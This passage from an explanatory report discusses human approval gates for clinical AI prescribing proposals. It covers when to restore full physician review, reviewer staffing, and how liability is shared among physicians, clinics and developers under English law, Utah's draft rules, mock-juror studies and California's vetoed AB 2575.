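|---|---|
| New model version, or new instructions to the model | Every type of action the change could affect |
| New drug or new patient group | Proposals for that drug or group |
| Loss or change of a data source, such as laboratory results | Proposals that depend on it |
| Severe injury | Everything, until the clinic knows the cause |
| Cluster of errors | The type of action concerned, or everything if the cause is unclear |

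Changes to the software are easy to overlook. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where it had been overcautious. This might help patients, but the system would then be less cautious than the one physicians had reviewed, so its count should start again. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, describes a related danger, "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes after adoption that get less scrutiny than the original system did. Nolla's agreement requires all parties to sign any amendment to its written plan. But a new model version can behave differently even if the plan stays the same, so the clinic should require notice of every update.

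Utah requires a company to report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The report pauses any autonomous operation and returns the pilot to full physician review.

The clinic should define how many errors count as a cluster, or managers will argue about whether they are seeing one. If it samples 100 renewals a month and expects 0.5% to be wrong, it will find two or more errors in about 9% of months by chance. Restoring the gate at two errors would therefore cause roughly one false alarm a year. Restoring it at three would cause one about every six years, but a real deterioration might take longer to notice. For blood thinners, the clinic should accept the extra false alarms that come with the two-error threshold, and a single severe error should be enough to restore the gate.

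The clinic also has to keep enough reviewers available. With 3,000 renewals a month and four minutes per review, checking a 10% sample takes 20 hours a month, and approving every renewal takes 200. A clinic that has let its reviewers go can turn the gate back on in the software within minutes, but it will have nobody to review the renewals.

Leaving a proposed renewal unanswered can be dangerous because the patient may run out of the drug, and stopping apixaban suddenly raises the risk of a stroke. Before loosening the gate, the clinic should therefore write a standing protocol for a short bridging supply at the existing dose, with exceptions for patients who report bleeding or another warning sign. If the clinic then has to reinstate the gate overnight, most patients can keep taking their medicine until a physician reviews their case, and the on-call doctor can handle the exceptions.

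## Who answers for harm after an approval or a missed one

Even a well-tested approval step will sometimes let a wrong proposal through or delay a right one. Someone may then have to compensate the injured person, face a disciplinary hearing or explain what happened. Usually several people and organisations contributed to the harm, and what each could have controlled depends on how the approval step failed.

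| What happened | Within the reviewer's control | Within the clinic's or agency's control | Within the developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approved a wrong proposal | How carefully she read it, and whether she asked for help | Her workload, her training and what her screen showed | The system's accuracy and the limits the developer disclosed |
| The reviewer refused a right proposal | Her reasons, and whether she consulted a colleague | Second opinions on refusals, and follow-up of the patient | Whether the proposal came with evidence she could check |
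| A right proposal waited because nobody answered | Opening her queue, and reporting that it was too long | Staffing, deadlines, escalation and the safe interim state | Whether alerts arrived, and how many proposals the system made |
| The software carried out a wrong proposal after the veto window closed | Opening it in time, if her workload allowed | The decision to let silence count as permission, and the length of the window | The error rate, and whether the product allowed that setting for a dangerous action |

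Suppose the AI system proposed 10 mg of amlodipine without accounting for a note about dizziness, the physician approved it, and the 67-year-old woman fell and broke her hip. Only the physician's name is on the order, but the physician, the clinic and the developer could each have prevented the fall. The physician could have opened the notes. The clinic decided how many proposals the physician had to review and whether the note appeared on her screen, and the developer decided which notes the system read.

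A physician who didn't respond to a proposal may never have seen it. She is partly responsible if she ignored reminders for a week, but hardly at all if she was on leave and the clinic had promised to arrange cover. If a wrong dose goes ahead because nobody vetoed it in time, the clinic can't fairly call her silence a decision, since the clinic chose to treat silence as approval.

### The moral crumple zone

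The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an accident may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it.

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, apply Elish and Hwang's idea of a "liability sponge" to medicine. They imagine a clinic that buys a very accurate AI system and makes its physicians "controllers" who only validate or flag its suggestions. Because checking is quicker than a full assessment, the clinic gives each physician more patients, until they only have time to accept the suggestions. Several parties may share liability for a resulting injury, but the physician may bear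 a larger share than her actual influence justifies, including blame for a workflow the clinic designed.

An authorisation gate can easily have this effect, since its purpose is to attach a named person to each action. Whether it does depends on whether the conditions for a valid approval were met. It is fair to blame the physician for a careless click if she had the records, enough time and real freedom to refuse. But if she had 30 seconds and a summary that left out the dizziness, her signature mainly gives the clinic someone to blame.

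Not all past cases fit Elish's pattern. In the lawsuits over Cigna's bulk denials, the patients sued the company, and in Michigan and Australia the governments paid the settlements. But those scandals involved thousands of people, and the common cause was easy to see. It is harder to see in the case of a single patient with a broken hip, where there is only one order with one person's name on it.

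Good records of an approval can count against the institution instead of the physician. A log showing that she received 300 proposals that day is evidence about the clinic's staffing as well as how careful she was. A log of only her approval would leave her in a weaker position, so the clinic should also record the length of her queue and exactly what her screen displayed.

### Ordinary negligence law

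Under English law, a doctor must show the skill of an ordinary competent doctor in the same field. In *Bolam*, a 1957 case, the court held that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. Since *Bolitho*, decided in 1997, a court can reject an accepted practice that has no logical basis. A doctor who approves an AI's proposals without reading them probably couldn't defend herself by showing that her whole department does the same.

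A doctor who refuses a correct proposal is not automatically negligent, even if the AI system is usually more accurate than she is. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that the legal test is what a human could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances, and that better average performance alone does not oblige a doctor to defer. In Berz's view, a duty to defer arises only if the institution has endorsed the system and the doctor has enough information to judge its advice. This would move some of the burden to whoever chose and approved the system.

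Courts already expect a doctor who departs from an established protocol to explain why, so a physician who refuses an AI's proposal is safer if she has written down her reason. Berz also argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to document or disclose information it controlled.

### Utah's draft liability rules

The Utah draft of November 2026 would divide responsibility more explicitly. Nonalgorithmic reports that, under the draft, neither using AI nor declining to use it would in itself breach the standard of care. If a clinician acted on a wrong AI output, a court would presume that her care was adequate unless the system had displayed something that could reasonably have let her spot the mistake. The patient could rebut this presumption by proving that a reasonable provider would have noticed the mistake.

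The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer, including their choices in "selecting, configuring, deploying, or monitoring the system". If the clinic's screen hid the note about dizziness, the physician might keep the presumption while the clinic had to defend the screen. The clinic would therefore have good reason to display evidence against each proposal.

A stricter rule would apply to systems that act before a clinician reviews the output. Anyone controlling such a system would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. Controllers would include the developer and anyone else with formal or practical power to set up, steer, restrict or switch off the system. A patient could claim full damages from a single controller. Nonalgorithmic points out that the wording may also cover a hospital that configures the software. The state could not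 waive malpractice liability in its temporary agreements with companies.

The draft does not count an unused chance to object as review, so a clinic that let doses go ahead when nobody vetoed them in time would probably come under the stricter rule. It could avoid that by holding each proposed dose until someone responded.

The strength of the clinician's presumption depends on what a "reasonable provider" would notice, which a jury would decide case by case. If most competent physicians miss a type of error, as they did with the faulty AI-drafted replies to patients, a patient will struggle to prove that their own physician should have caught it. The patient would then have to show that the hospital was at fault, perhaps for relying on reviewers despite knowing that they caught only a third of such errors.

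This gives hospitals a reason not to measure how many planted test cases their reviewers catch. A poor catch rate is evidence against the hospital, which could otherwise say it did not know. Berz's argument about missing documentation would help to correct this if courts accepted that the hospital ought to have measured.

### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how ordinary people assign blame when a doctor and an AI system disagree. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which participants read about a radiologist who was being sued after missing an abnormality on a scan. The abnormality was a brain bleed for 652 participants and lung cancer for another 682.

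The researchers randomly assigned the participants in each group to one of five versions, in which the radiologist made the same mistake but the AI system's role varied. Participants then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results.

| Version | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
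|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and participants learned that half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, contradicting a correct AI system raised the share of people who blamed the radiologist by almost 17 percentage points compared with using no AI. When the AI system also missed the bleed, there was no clear difference from using no AI. Information about the system's errors reduced blame in both the brain bleed and cancer cases, though less in the cancer case.

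A later experiment, published in March 2026, varied when the radiologist read the scan. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI system had correctly flagged, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In one version he read the scan once, after the flag. In the other he read it both before and after seeing the flag, and missed the bleed each time. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. The second figure is close to the earlier result with no AI.

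The 22-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval roughly 11 to 33). But participants answered online after reading a short account, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate with each other. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. The experiments asked about missed findings on scans, not about a physician who approved a wrong dose.

### The incentive to agree

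If the results apply to a required authorisation step, a physician is less likely to be blamed for approving a wrong proposal than for refusing a right one. In the brain bleed case, 50% of participants blamed the radiologist when the AI system had made the same mistake, and 73% did when the AI system had been right.

Suppose carrying out a wrong proposal does nine times as much harm as refusing a right one. A physician who thinks only of the patient should refuse once the chance of an error exceeds 10%. If she also weighs each kind of harm by the chance that a jury would blame her for it, she refuses only once the chance of an error exceeds about 14%. This change is modest for one proposal, but over thousands it would let through more wrong ones, adding to the effect of automation bias.

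Baird thinks radiologists already have too many reasons not to disagree with AI. In Penn State's account, he warns that this leads to unnecessary follow-up tests and anxiety for patients. A human authorisation requirement could cause the same kind of harm through unnecessary treatment.

More accurate AI systems could strengthen the incentive to follow them. Participants were lenient towards a radiologist who overruled an alarm when they knew that half the alarms were false. They might be much harsher if they learned that the system was right 98% of the time, although the researchers did not test this. The Utah presumption, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, would protect only a clinician who acts on an incorrect output. Giving similar protection to a clinician who rejects a correct one for a sensible, recorded reason would treat the two choices more equally.

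The 2026 experiment gives reviewers a useful incentive to reach their own judgment before seeing the proposal. The gate software can record that judgment and prove when it was made. But a clinic might collect hasty first opinions purely for legal protection, since the log would look much the same as one of careful opinions. A second reading also takes time that other patients may need.

### California's vetoed bill

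California's legislature passed a bill to protect clinicians who disagree with AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The bill, AB 2575 by Assemblymember Liz Ortega, contains two provisions relevant to responsibility in the text published by CalMatters.

One would have barred employers from punishing a worker in direct patient care solely for overriding an AI recommendation or for relying on one. Unlike the Utah presumption, it covered both choices. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, and the state's Labor Commissioner would have investigated complaints.

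The other concerned "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. A developer or hospital could no longer have argued that a clinician's failure to override the AI system freed it from liability. It could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault, or that it had taken reasonable precautions.

The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* argues that nurses catch errors every day before they reach patients, and that companies should not be able to scapegoat health workers for faulty tools. A union leader quoted in the same press release acknowledged that supporters were also concerned about jobs.

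A coalition of hospitals, physicians, health plans and other groups opposed AB 2575. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) warns that the bill would have let workers ignore potentially life-saving advice without supervision, and stopped hospitals from correcting bad judgment through discipline or peer review. It also objects to the cost of the bill's disclosure rules. The danger is real, because a patient may die if a nurse wrongly dismisses a sepsis warning. But the bill's word "solely", and the duties the bill preserved, left hospitals more room to discipline poor care than the letter suggests.

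The same letter assures senators that health professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility", but objects to giving them unrestrained authority to override. A clinician who has full responsibility but restricted authority to override is in the position Elish describes.

In his message, Newsom made the narrower objection that the retaliation rule would make the Labor Commissioner decide clinical questions outside that office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). To avoid this, the bill stated that the Commissioner need not rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care. But it would be hard to tell whether a worker was punished for disagreeing or for bad care without judging the care. The message did not discuss the liability provision, so Newsom's view of it is unknown.

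Despite the veto, unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. Newsom also signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment.

California has only partly settled who is liable. Under AB 316, a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI system caused the harm autonomously (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025), but it can still argue that a nurse should have overridden the system. That argument may often fail, because another person's later mistake usually relieves a defendant of liability only if it was hard to foresee, and reviewers' tendency to accept AI advice is well known.

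### Liability for harm caused by a hold

No statute or judgment appears to settle who is liable when a patient is harmed because no one responded in time to a correct AI proposal. The analysis below is therefore an inference from the ordinary duty to run a clinic with reasonable care.

Courts weigh how likely and how serious a harm is against the burden of preventing it. A clinic can see from its own log how often proposals expire unanswered, so it can foresee the harm. It can prevent much of that harm by adding a reviewer, enrolling fewer patients or escalating sooner. If it knowingly runs a queue in which a third of proposals miss their deadline, the clinic is mainly responsible. The physician would share responsibility if she ignored proposals she had time to read, as would the developer if its alerts never arrived.

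The clinic might reply that the hold left the woman no worse off, because without the AI system nobody would have looked at her home readings before her next appointment. This defence is serious but has two weaknesses. A patient who sends readings every day may reasonably believe that somebody is watching them, and so may not ring the clinic herself. The clinic also had the warning in its queue, and English law takes a defendant's special knowledge into account.

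Even a clearly negligent clinic might pay nothing, because the patient must prove a more than 50% chance that the delay caused her injury. Long delays in stepping up blood pressure treatment are associated with a 12% higher risk. If the delays caused all of that increase, they would still account for only about 11% of the events among delayed patients. A fall the day after a proposal to stop the drug went unanswered would be much easier to link to the delay.

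A benefit applicant would be more likely to seek back payments, make a formal complaint or ask a court to order the agency to decide than to bring a negligence claim.

Lawsuits will therefore do little to discourage long holds on routine treatment, although the combined harm could be large. A licensing authority is better placed to act because it can examine the whole queue of proposals without proving what caused one patient's stroke. The Utah draft would require hospitals to state in writing, for each AI tool, when a clinician must review its output and who is told when the tool fails. The state would enforce this through the hospital's licence. The draft could also require hospitals to report how many proposals expire unanswered.
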